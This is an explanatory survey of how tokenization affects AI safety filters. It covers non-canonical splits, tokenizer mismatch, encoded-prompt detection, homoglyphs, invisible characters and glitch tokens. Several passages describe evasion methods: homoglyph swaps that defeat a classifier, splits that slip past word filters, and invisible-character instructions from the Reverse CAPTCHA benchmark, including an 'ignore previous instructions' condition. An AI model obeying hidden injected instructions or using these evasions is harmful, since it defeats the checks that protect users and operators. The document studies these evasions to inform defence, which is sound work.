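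Pretraining can also make a model's internal states less sensitive to how text is split into tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) compared the states that OLMo-2-7B produced for different splits of the same programming prompts. During pretraining, the average difference from the canonical split's state shrank in every plotted layer except the last, but it never disappeared.

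### How early layers rebuild words

In the input table, the vectors for a word's pieces don't need to be near the vector for the whole word. If a tokenizer splits "cats" into ca+ts and "bats" into ba+ts, the piece "ts" has the same vector in both, which doesn't identify the animal. The representation at "ts" can distinguish the two words only after attention brings in information from the first piece.

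In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the layer at which a representation of the whole word appears in Llama2-7B. They split words that the model normally receives as one token into two to five tokens. After each layer, they compared the hidden state at the last token with every input embedding in the model's vocabulary. From about layer 8, the closest embedding was often the original word's, and the match rate peaked at over 80% in layer 15. For 93.2% of the words, the original word's embedding was the closest match in at least one layer.

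Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the rebuilt word. They split country names in two and asked for the capitals. Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately after attention has combined information across positions. When the researchers blocked the feed-forward updates that carried the country's name, accuracy fell from 88% to 41%. Blocking the same number of random updates lowered it only to 74%, so most of the loss came from removing the name.

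*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced the first steps by copying internal values from one run of Llama2-7B to another. It measured success by how closely the last piece's state, in a layer near the end of the model, resembled the state for the unsplit word. The split po+or worked well for "poor", but err+or worked badly for "error". Both end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first. Across thousands of such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output from the successful run to the failed one closed 53% of the gap on average.

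They then used pairs with the same first piece, such as fo+lder and fo+od. Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries a signal from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found these two steps in all twelve models they tested, although some models spread them over as many as ten layers.

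Some splits of the same word preserve its meaning much better than others. After ad+vanced, the model predicted continuations such as "technology", as it did after the unsplit "advanced". After advance+d, it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

Models also reconstruct canonical tokens from single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between letters of the same canonical token in the early layers. The models then recovered fewer tokens and answered fewer questions correctly. But the share of tokens a model recovers doesn't predict how much accuracy it loses when text is split into characters. On easy science questions, Llama-3.2-3B recovered up to 70% of the canonical tokens and lost 35.8 points, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered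 at most 54% and lost only 2.3.

A filter that blocks "cats" and its neighbours in the input table could therefore miss ca+ts, because the two inputs become similar only in later layers. A filter on internal states would be more likely to catch it, but it wouldn't catch every word. Kaplan and colleagues also tested words that normally take several tokens, by feeding the last piece's state back to the model and asking it to repeat the word. For 22.6% of these words, the model failed to do so whichever layer the state came from.

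### Who can choose the split

Geh and colleagues found that safety training covers non-canonical splits less well than canonical ones. This threatens a service only if someone can choose how the tokenizer splits the text. Chat users can't, because the server runs the tokenizer. They can change the split only by changing the characters, for example with a typo or an extra space, which also changes the string a word filter checks.

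Anyone who runs an open model can give it any token sequence. Software that sends token IDs directly to a model can do the same, and *ProRL Agent* (2026), a system for training AI agents, is designed to work this way. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes another training system, in which agents instead send ordinary messages and the server converts them to tokens. The server overrides any token data an agent supplies.

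Unusual splits can also arise by accident. A model generates one token at a time, so it may write token+iza+tion even though its tokenizer would have produced token+ization. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) notes that decoding a model's output and tokenizing it again doesn't always return the original token IDs. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a chat interface that rebuilds the conversation from text at every turn, so tokens can change during an ordinary conversation, although ordinary text usually keeps its original tokens. Unusual splits can also be useful. Tang and colleagues used them to repair 85% of glitch tokens.

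A service that accepts token IDs can remove unusual splits by decoding every input and retokenizing it. Geh and colleagues warn that this can lose information, because some vocabularies have several IDs for the same string. Gemma 2 has 8,381 pairs of such IDs. The service also needs a rule for text that spells out a control token, since retokenizing could turn ordinary characters into the control token itself.

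### When the filter and the model use different tokenizers

Many services run a separate, smaller model as a filter, and it often has its own tokenizer. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compared the tokenizers of DeBERTa, a language model that developers often turn into a classifier, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Random sequences of 20 DeBERTa tokens became about 35 Llama Guard tokens on average, though the difference is probably smaller for ordinary text.

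A mismatch can leave part of a message unchecked. Suppose a filter can read at most 512 tokens, and a message takes 400 tokens in the main model. At the same ratio, the message would take about 690 tokens in the filter, so the filter would not read the last quarter.

Methods that depend on particular tokens can fail completely when the tokenizer changes. One example is watermarking, which creates a statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens so that software can recognise the text as AI-generated. *ByteMark* (2026) tested several watermark detectors with the wrong tokenizer, and most of them largely stopped working. ByteMark's own detector works on bytes, and its scores didn't change. A filter that compares strings is also unaffected by the choice of tokenizer, but a list of token identifiers made for another tokenizer would block unrelated text.

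### Counting characters per token

A large model may also be able to read a message in a simple cipher that its filter can't. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) presents a detector that finds such messages without decoding them. Tokenizers have long tokens for common strings, but encoded text contains few of those strings, so it breaks into many short pieces. In one of the paper's examples, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter cipher, it took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

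Zychlinski and Kainan tested whether the number of characters per token could separate encoded from ordinary prompts. They used about 20,000 English prompts, five encoded versions of each, and the tokenizers of four models. The best cutoffs were between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, with an accuracy of 99.1% to 99.9%. They chose the cutoffs on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, but this probably inflated the results very little because they adjusted only one number and had about 120,000 prompts. Still, if even 0.5% of ordinary prompts fell below the cutoff, a service with a million ordinary prompts a day would wrongly flag 5,000 of them.

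The detector has a bigger problem with text that doesn't resemble the test prompts. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the detector mistakenly flags them as encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan propose a second check with GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese character across several tokens. Decoding these tokens separately produces more characters than the original text contains, while English and encoded English produce the same number. The filter can then exempt Chinese and Arabic prompts from the cutoff, but the study didn't test encoded messages in those languages.

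An attacker could also hide a short encoded passage in a long message, where the ordinary text would raise the average. The detector can catch this by checking a few tokens at a time. The paper illustrates this with a window of five tokens but gives no error rates. Such short windows could easily flag product codes, web addresses and unusual names.

The detector wouldn't reliably catch unusual splits of plain text either. If it receives text and tokenizes it, it gets the canonical sequence and a normal count. If it counts identifiers supplied by someone else, a split such as token+iza+tion still averages four characters per token, well above every cutoff. Only much finer splits would fall below the cutoff, and models generally handle those worst. A service can find unusual splits more reliably by decoding the identifiers, tokenizing the text again and checking whether the two sequences match,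 but this would also flag some text that a model generated.

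## Look-alike and invisible characters

Chat users can't choose how the tokenizer splits their text, but they can choose which characters they type. Suppose a visitor to the website that deletes "recipe" types the word with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. The word looks the same on screen, but the filter finds no match, and the tokenizer produces different identifiers. This helps the visitor only if the model still responds as it would to "recipe".

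### Kinds of variants

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are homoglyphs, and each is a letter in its own alphabet.

Compatibility variants are alternative forms of one character, such as superscript digits, circled numbers and full-width letters, which match the width of Chinese characters. Unicode added them largely to stay compatible with older character sets and to support mathematical notation (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, 2026). They can appear in text without anyone typing them on purpose. In April 2025, for example, the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI models were leaving narrow no-break spaces in long answers. Some people took these for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI called them a side effect of training.

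A combining mark attaches to the letter before it. The letter "é" can be a single character or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, and the two versions look identical.

Invisible characters take up no space on screen. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 codes in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories had no visible effect when tested in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Some may be visible in other software. Many also have a function. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) explains that the emoji of a face with spiral eyes consists of two other emojis and an invisible character that joins them.

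### Three codes for "a"

The table shows what two common clean-up steps do to the word "a". Unicode codes are base-16 numbers written after "U+", so U+0061 is 97.

| Character | Code | Bytes in UTF-8 | After NFKC | After NFKC and a confusables table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin a | U+0061 | 1 | Latin a | Latin a |
| Full-width a | U+FF41 | 3 | Latin a | Latin a |
| Cyrillic a | U+0430 | 2 | Cyrillic a | Latin a |

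NFKC is one of four normalisation forms, which are standard ways to rewrite text so that equivalent versions become identical. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) bases them on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, like the two versions of "é". Compatibility-equivalent characters stand for the same abstract character but may look different, like the Latin and full-width "a".

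The form NFD splits "é" into a letter and an accent, while NFC splits it and then joins the parts again. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace compatibility variants with their plain forms. NFC therefore leaves the full-width "a" alone, while NFKC turns it into the ordinary Latin "a". None of the four forms changes the Cyrillic "а", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter.

NFKC can also change what a text means, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text. It says NFKC is like converting text to upper or lower case, which helps with some comparisons but discards information.

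Few tokenizers apply NFKC themselves. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 widely used tokenizers and found that ten did no Unicode normalisation. Only the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, used NFKC. Without normalisation, a vocabulary can contain two tokens that look alike, such as one for each version of "é", and each has its own embedding.

To match the Cyrillic "a" with the Latin one, a filter needs a confusables table, which lists characters that people could mistake for each other. The standard table is part of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39. It maps about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For each string, a program splits accented letters into their parts, deletes invisible characters, replaces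 each remaining character with the table's representative for its group, and splits accented letters again. In the standard, the result is called a skeleton, and two strings with the same skeleton are confusable.

Skeletons are for comparing strings, so a filter shouldn't pass them to the model. In the standard's example, the digit 1 becomes a lower-case L, so "11 apples" would become "ll apples". A safer design compares the skeleton of the message with the skeletons of the listed words and, if nothing matches, sends the original message. The 31 disagreements in paultendo's title mean the result can also depend on whether the filter applies NFKC or the table first.

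### What a confusables table costs other users

A table that treats Cyrillic letters as disguised Latin ones makes mistakes on ordinary Russian. All three letters of the Russian word "сор" (litter) have Latin look-alikes, so a filter that compared skeletons would flag it if an English word list contained "cop". The Unicode Consortium warns that checks for such matches are likely to flag many legitimate strings in both alphabets. If the filter also rewrote the text, most Russian words would turn into mixtures of Latin and Cyrillic letters, because only some Cyrillic letters have Latin look-alikes.

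A filter could instead reject any word that mixes alphabets. This accepts ordinary Russian but misses words spelled entirely with look-alikes from another alphabet. The standard's example is "scope" written in Cyrillic letters.

A mixed-alphabet check also misses most compatibility variants. Nemecek and colleagues studied watermarks that hide a signal in finished text by swapping characters. They calculated how much information the swaps could carry in 40 language varieties, and how much would survive various filters. At one common setting, a mixed-alphabet check left 94% to 98% of that information in languages with Latin letters, where most possible swaps are compatibility variants. It left only about 65% in a group of South and South-East Asian scripts, because their look-alikes come mostly from related scripts, such as Bengali and Tirhuta.

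People compile the confusables table by hand, and Nemecek and colleagues note that it has few entries for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indic scripts. A company that uses it to protect a Hindi word list may therefore miss more look-alikes than one that uses it for an English list.

### Why a small classifier fails where a large model copes

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested how homoglyphs affect a small classifier of the kind many services use as a filter. The classifier was based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and trained to recognise machine-written text. They replaced characters in machine-written English texts with homoglyphs and counted how many texts escaped detection.

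| Substitution rate | Average swaps per text | Texts that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% |

Detection fell from 100% to 59% at a substitution rate of 20% and then levelled off. Creanga and Dinu attribute the fall to tokenization, because one foreign letter can break a common token into rare pieces that the classifier learned little about in training. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing 10% of the characters altered the tokenization 70% of the time. Broken tokens could also explain the plateau, since further swaps add little once most of the common tokens are gone, but the experiment didn't test that.

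Changing nearly all the wording hurt detection far less than character changes that a reader wouldn't notice. After Creanga and Dinu had another model rewrite the texts three times to sound more human, the classifier still caught 95% of them.

NFKC normalization didn't help, and 41% of the texts still escaped detection. A lookup table that mapped common homoglyphs to Latin letters cut that share to 2%. The study tested only one classifier and only English text. The classifier's perfect score before the swaps is also less impressive than it looks, because at its default setting it labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine text.

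A large chat model can interpret a request with swapped letters if enough of the usual tokens remain. It may have learned from its training data that a character can stand for the usual one, or it may infer the word from the rest of the sentence. A small classifier placed in front of the model relies on the usual tokens as evidence, so it can misread a message that the model interprets correctly and let it through.

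Even fairly small language models can often answer a question without recognising a look-alike letter in it. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, and asked them simple questions such as the capital of France. When the questions contained homoglyphs, the models lost 11% of their accuracy on average. The models were trained on English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, so they had probably seen little Cyrillic. They may have answered mostly from the words that remained intact, as models did when Ismailov and Asanova deleted most of a programming exercise.

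Decorative Unicode lettering was much harder, and the models lost 53% of their accuracy on it, perhaps because decoration usually changes every letter and leaves no words intact. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 11%, because NFKC had turned the decorated letters back into ordinary ones. It had no such advantage on homoglyphs, where it lost only 3% but so did the model with Phi-3's tokenizer, which does no normalisation. The English questions in this part of the benchmark come from a set of only 40, so small differences between the models mean little.

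### Homework that chat models misread

Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to discourage students from pasting homework into chatbots. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, they took 69 text-only questions from a discrete mathematics course and looked for versions that a person could read but ChatGPT and Gemini would answer wrongly.

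Swapping letters alone usually failed to stop the models from answering correctly. They answered one well-known question correctly even after the researchers had altered nearly every character, which made it hard for people to read. The models had probably seen many of these textbook problems during training. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from a familiar question, the models put it back without comment. A correct answer to a disguised question therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the characters.

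The models had trouble with look-alike digits. When a question contained an unusual look-alike of the digit 7, ChatGPT read it once as π and once as 1, and another time left the number out. The rest of a word usually reveals a missing letter, but any digit could take the place of the 7 in "7x". The researchers also replaced the 8 in a famous puzzle about an 8-gallon jug with a look-alike of 6, and Gemini still solved the 8-gallon version.

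Alexander and colleagues eventually found a version of every question that misled the models, in fewer than two attempts on average. This doesn't measure how often models fail on homoglyphs, because the researchers first asked the models to identify individual look-alikes and then used ones the models got wrong. They also reworded questions to make them less familiar. But their initial check shows that the models recognised some look-alikes and not others.

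### Equivalence without closeness

The argument that a forbidden token has close neighbours doesn't apply well to homoglyphs. A model gets no information about the shapes of letters, so two tokens don't get similar vectors just because they look alike. On its own, the Latin "a" is an English article, while the Cyrillic "а" is a Russian conjunction that means roughly "and" or "but". They appear in different sentences, so training pushes their vectors apart. Their vectors would be close in a table like Bochkov's, which he computed from images of the tokens, but ordinary models don't use such tables.

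A foreign letter in a longer word usually splits it into several tokens, and their vectors aren't necessarily close to the whole word's vector. None of these studies measured the distances, so some variants may be close.

If the model treats the two versions alike, it does so in its later layers, as it does with unusual splits of a word. It either learned to do this from text containing such variants or relies on the context. How well this works therefore varies by character, and nobody can predict it from the input table alone. The same applies to altered spellings of control markers.

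### Hidden instructions

Invisible characters can also carry a message of their own. The *Reverse CAPTCHA* benchmark (Graves, 2026) tests whether models follow instructions that people can't see.

Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. He used two encodings, which represent letters with invisible characters in different ways. He tested each encoding under four conditions: no hint, a hint that hidden characters were present, full decoding rules, and full decoding rules with a hidden message telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Adding a control with no hidden text made nine versions of each question, or 270 cases. He ran them on five models from two companies, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 answers. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer, averaged over both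 encodings and all four conditions.

| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because the models could write a short program to decode the text. But the averages also depend heavily on the hints. With no hint or tool, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, the rates were between 0% and 11%. With both, some models followed it in nearly every case.

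Most of the high rates therefore show what a model can decode when someone tells it to look. A person who hides text in a web page usually can't add a hint to the system prompt. Graves points out that some attackers could supply one, for example if they control the description of a tool the model uses.

The two companies' models also responded to different encodings. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in one encoding. GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions in that encoding but followed about 70% of those in the other. Graves suspects that the tokenizers or the training data explain the difference, but he didn't inspect them.

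Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions lowered the rate for Opus from 32.0% to 23.9%, but the rate for Sonnet was higher with these messages, at 59.6% instead of 43.7%. Graves suggests that the forceful wording may have made Sonnet more obedient. However, these messages always included full decoding rules, while the average for the milder messages appears to include cases with fewer hints or none. The additional hints alone could explain Sonnet's increase.

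Homoglyphs are a useful disguise when the model treats two different characters as the same, but a hidden message gets through only if the model can tell the invisible characters apart, because their exact order spells out the text.

### What a filter can remove completely

A filter can completely remove differences in combining marks by applying NFC, which gives all canonically equivalent versions of a text the same form without changing how the text should look.

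NFKC does the same for compatibility variants, but only if the software uses up-to-date Unicode data. It also erases distinctions such as superscripts. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests, it removed 96% of compatibility variants and missed the rest because Python's built-in library used an older version of Unicode that lacked some newer characters. It left 93% of the look-alikes from other scripts in place. Di Cristofaro found a similar gap in SketchEngine, a tool for analysing large collections of text, which applied NFKC but skipped some letters from less common parts of Unicode. A service that receives text in pieces also has to normalise it again after joining the pieces, because an accent at the start of one may belong to a letter at the end of the previous one.

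Invisible characters are easy to delete, but some languages need them. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names of" without it. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs one to display correctly. Deleting these characters would also split some emojis into their parts. The Consortium's standard has rules that allow two invisible characters only where a script may need them. These rules preserve ordinary text but still allow the characters in some places where they make no visible difference.

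A filter can remove only the homoglyphs on its list. When Nemecek and colleagues cleaned text by replacing look-alikes using a confusables table, applying compatibility normalisation, making spaces uniform and deleting invisible characters, their watermark detector did no better than chance in any of the 40 language varieties. But they had chosen the watermark's characters from the same Unicode data that the clean-up used, so the test couldn't show what happens with look-alikes missing from the table.

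An English-only service could go further and accept only unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. This would keep out Cyrillic letters, full-width letters and invisible characters without any table, but it would also reject "café" and many people's names. A few look-alikes would remain, such as the digit 1 and the lower-case L.

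## Glitch tokens: when the exact token does matter

Removing a space can change a model's answer when the result is a single token that the model misinterprets. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but it described "fortawesome", a single token in its vocabulary, as a game about building forts.

Glitch tokens are the main counterexample to the argument that a token's neighbours can replace it. The vectors closest to a glitch token's vector may be unrelated to the meaning of its text, and other tokens that spell the same text can have a very different effect. A filter that looks for exact tokens can therefore work in this case.

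### How a token misses its training

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often use different text for each. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data gets its own token. If the model's training data rarely contains that string, the model learns almost nothing about the token.

Usernames are a typical source of glitch tokens. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reports that GPT-4 read this string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when people asked the model to repeat it. The string, including its leading space, was a single token. It probably came from the Reddit user davidjl123, who had posted 163,477 times in a counting forum.

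Sometimes a single document is enough to put a token in a tokenizer's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched the public data used to train the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a family of programming models. They traced several long tokens to one document that demonstrated how long a variable name can be in Java. A token for a Swiss German dialect came from one file of solutions to a word game.

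Byte-pair encoding also leaves behind fragments of longer tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for " TheNitrome" because it was an intermediate step in building the token for the username " TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the fragment rarely appears on its own. *A new class of glitch tokens* reports that the fragment "ortunately" behaved like a glitch token, while more frequent fragments such as " volunte" did not.

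Training adjusts the input vectors of the tokens the model reads. If a token never appears, nothing moves its vector towards those of words with similar uses. The vector may stay near its random starting point, or it may shrink towards zero if the developers use weight decay, as many do, which makes the model's numbers slightly smaller at every step.

A username and an unused byte can therefore end up as neighbours just because both vectors have shrunk. The model may respond to them similarly because their vectors are so close, but that doesn't make their texts similar in meaning. Robinson and colleagues tested for a different problem, irregular neighbourhoods, which can also occur around well-trained words.

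### Finding neglected tokens from their vectors

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) brought these tokens to wide attention in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They found that some strings, including the one in the title, made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. Many of these strings made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer seemed to have the problem, but Rumbelow and Watkins could still reproduce it in OpenAI's testing interface.

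Land and Bartolo automated the search with two indicators. For models with separate input and output tables, they used the length of each input vector. A very short vector suggests that weight decay has shrunk it without any training updates to counter the decay.

This doesn't work for models that use one table for both purposes, because the output step changes every token's vector, even when the token never appears. At each position, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of the others. A token that is never correct keeps getting pushed in much the same direction, so neglected tokens end up pointing the same way. Land and Bartolo start with a set $R$ of tokens that the model almost certainly never saw, such as reserved entries, and average their output vectors:

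$$u=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}E_i \qquad\qquad d_i = 1-\frac{E_i\cdot u}{|E_i|\,|u|}$$

Here $E_i$ is the output vector of token $i$, and $d_i$ is its cosine distance from the average, u. The smaller the distance, the more likely the token was rare in the model's training data. If u is (−1.0, −1.0), a token at (−0.9, −1.1) has a distance of 0.005, while one at (1.0, −0.5) has a distance of 1.32. Closeness to u is evidence about a token's training history rather than its meaning.

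Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of tokens that looked most undertrained with prompts that would make a model repeat an ordinary token with high probability. They confirmed a candidate if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt. In OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data, this confirmed 175 of 993 candidates. Testing the whole vocabulary raised the total to 191, so the shortlist had caught 92% of the tokens that fail the test.

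In most of the models tested, confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Apart from vocabulary size, the number seemed to depend most on how much the tokenizer's training data differed from the model's. GPT-2 XL had 67 confirmed tokens. GPT-J, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 200. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had only 10. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, so a list of glitch tokens is specific to the model as well as the tokenizer.

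The check can also flag tokens that a model has learned well but almost never produces. Jamba, a model from AI21, had clearly learned its start-of-text marker, yet its probability of producing it was about one in 100 million. A control token that the check flags as a glitch token can still have a strong effect as input.

### What the reports on newer models show

Glitch tokens have persisted across several generations of models. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a token, " Nameeee", that those models mistook for an emoji or a mathematical expression. Tang and colleagues cite reports of the problem in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but only the GPT-5 report clearly describes a glitch token.

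That report is Finke (2025), *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. GPT-5's weights are secret, but Finke reports that it uses the same basic tokenizer as OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, so their embeddings can help identify candidate glitch tokens. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that he translates as "people". The script and spelling were wrong, but the meaning was close. That may be a coincidence, or the token may have appeared in training just often enough for the model to learn roughly what it means.

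Finke's results also show that vector length is a limited indicator. In gpt-oss, about 936 tokens had very short vectors, but nearly all of them were reserved tokens and bytes that ordinary text seldom or never contains. Many of the strange Chinese phrases in the vocabulary had unusually long vectors, so a search for short ones would have missed them. Finke asked several models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and name their language. The GPT models failed to recognise many of them, while Claude 4 always answered correctly, probably because its tokenizer splits these strings differently. A commenter on the post also pointed out that many factors affect a vector's length, so length alone doesn't show how often a model saw a token.

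For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a user's bug report whose title describes an infinite loop of repeated tokens. Models can fall into such loops after ordinary input, so a loop alone doesn't show that a glitch token caused it.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a different problem, in which a short, unfinished-looking prompt of ordinary words could make the model write the rest of the user's message instead of answering. Reworded versions also worked, so the effect didn't depend on one badly trained token. Hruss suggests that the model was behaving like a base model, which continues text because it hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant. Other users had mixed success in reproducing the effect.

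Better evidence that the problem persists comes from Tang and colleagues' own tests, which include recent open models such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4.

### Why the measured rates are so high

Tang and colleagues asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it character by character, and count its characters. They classified a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. The table shows how the total grows as the definition broadens.

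| Definition of a glitch token | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Fails repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Fails repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 glitch tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary, in the earlier Llama 3 8B. They tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens and counted a token only if the model gave it almost no probability when it was the correct answer. Tang and colleagues counted a token if the model gave any wrong answer. They also included tokens that contain only part of a character, which the model had to spell and count byte by byte.

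A model can know a word well and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues respond that at least 80% of the tokens in each vocabulary pass the length test, so they attribute the failures largely to particular tokens. But longer strings are harder to count, so a token may fail because of its length rather than poor training.

Most of these tokens also do little harm in ordinary use. Across four standard benchmarks and ten models, 1.9% of the test questions contained a glitch token. Tang and colleagues' repair changed the input for 489 of these questions, but it corrected only five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. The tokens matter more when the answer depends on them. In a sample of tasks, models had to answer questions about a name, copy a sentence or complete code, with a glitch token in the relevant place. Their average accuracy was 45.2%, and the repair raised it to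 67.8%.

Under this broad definition, many glitch tokens may still have useful neighbours. GlitchEdit, an earlier repair method from several of the same researchers, mixes a glitch token's vector with those of one to ten normal neighbours. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, it repaired an average of 58.39% of glitch tokens, which would be surprising if all their neighbours were arbitrary. The counterexample is strongest for the much smaller group of tokens that a model hardly saw in training.

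### Deleting the rule that makes the token

The obvious fix is to delete the merge rules that produce glitch tokens, so that the model receives the same text as shorter tokens, which it can often process correctly.

Tang and colleagues tried this on two models. It repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% of those in Qwen3.8-27B, but both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before:

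| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens repaired | about 8,100 | about 12,000 |
| Normal tokens broken | about 10,300 | about 14,200 |
| Glitch rate before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Glitch rate after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

The damage comes from removing rules that several tokens share. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. Without the rule that forms "rastructure", "Infrastructure" breaks into three tokens, and the model fails at least one of the tests on it. Because normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens, breaking even a small share of the normal ones can outweigh the repairs, as breaking 9.73% of them did in Llama.

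Deleting more rules to break the glitch tokens into smaller pieces did not solve this. Llama's repair rate fell to 33.14% and then rose to 37.84%, while Qwen's rose to 44.23% and then fell to 38.61%. The number of broken normal tokens grew each time.

### Splitting only the glitch token

GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues built in response, runs after the usual tokenization and replaces each glitch token listed in its table with normal tokens that spell the same text. It doesn't change the merge rules, so it can split "rastructure" when that token appears in the finished sequence, while "Infrastructure" keeps its own identifier.

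Most of the work goes into choosing the replacements beforehand. For each glitch token, a program looks for ways to spell the same bytes using only tokens that passed all three tests. It ranks these splits by how often their parts, and pairs of neighbouring parts, fail some additional prompts. It then tries up to eight of the best splits in the model. A split has to pass one new test each for repetition, spelling and length, and the program scores those that pass on 12 further prompts:

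$$U=\frac{\text{failures fixed}}{12}-2\times\frac{\text{successes broken}}{\text{successes before}}-0.02\times\frac{\text{tokens added}}{8}$$

Suppose the model originally succeeds on six of the 12 prompts. A split that fixes five of the six failures, breaks one success and adds two tokens scores 0.42 − 0.33 − 0.005, or about 0.08, which is above the threshold of 0.05. If the split broke two successes, its score would be negative and the program would reject it. The split with the highest score must pass four more prompts before it enters the table.

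GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across ten models, ranging from 80.50% to 91.04%. The average glitch rate fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. The best competing method, which adds a small trained component to the model, repaired 70.73%.

Most of the improvement came from choosing a split for each token separately. When Tang and colleagues undid the last merge of each glitch token without changing the merge rules, they repaired only 38% to 44% of the tokens in the three models they tested. Splitting the tokens into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the repair rate also rose with the number of alternative splits, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three to 98.7% for those with more than 50.

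No normal token became a glitch token in any of the models, because normal tokens aren't in the table and their identifiers never change. A repaired token could still affect the rest of its sentence, so Tang and colleagues tested this with questions about the ordinary words around repaired tokens, 500 for each of three models. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

### Why an exact list works here

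GlitchPatch relies on exact matching, which fails easily in a word filter. Exact matching works here partly because the targets are finite and known. A program can test all 248,320 entries in Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary, whereas nobody can list every way to ask for a recipe. The table also uses the service's own tokenizer, so each target has exactly one identifier and needs no spelling variants.

The repair depends on the model's ability to understand a word even when it is split into different tokens. With a glitch token, this ability restores the answer the user wanted, but it is also why a forbidden word can still have its effect after its usual token is removed.

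A model can handle a token differently after further training, so a developer has to rebuild the list whenever the weights or the tokenizer change. Building it took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors, depending on the model.

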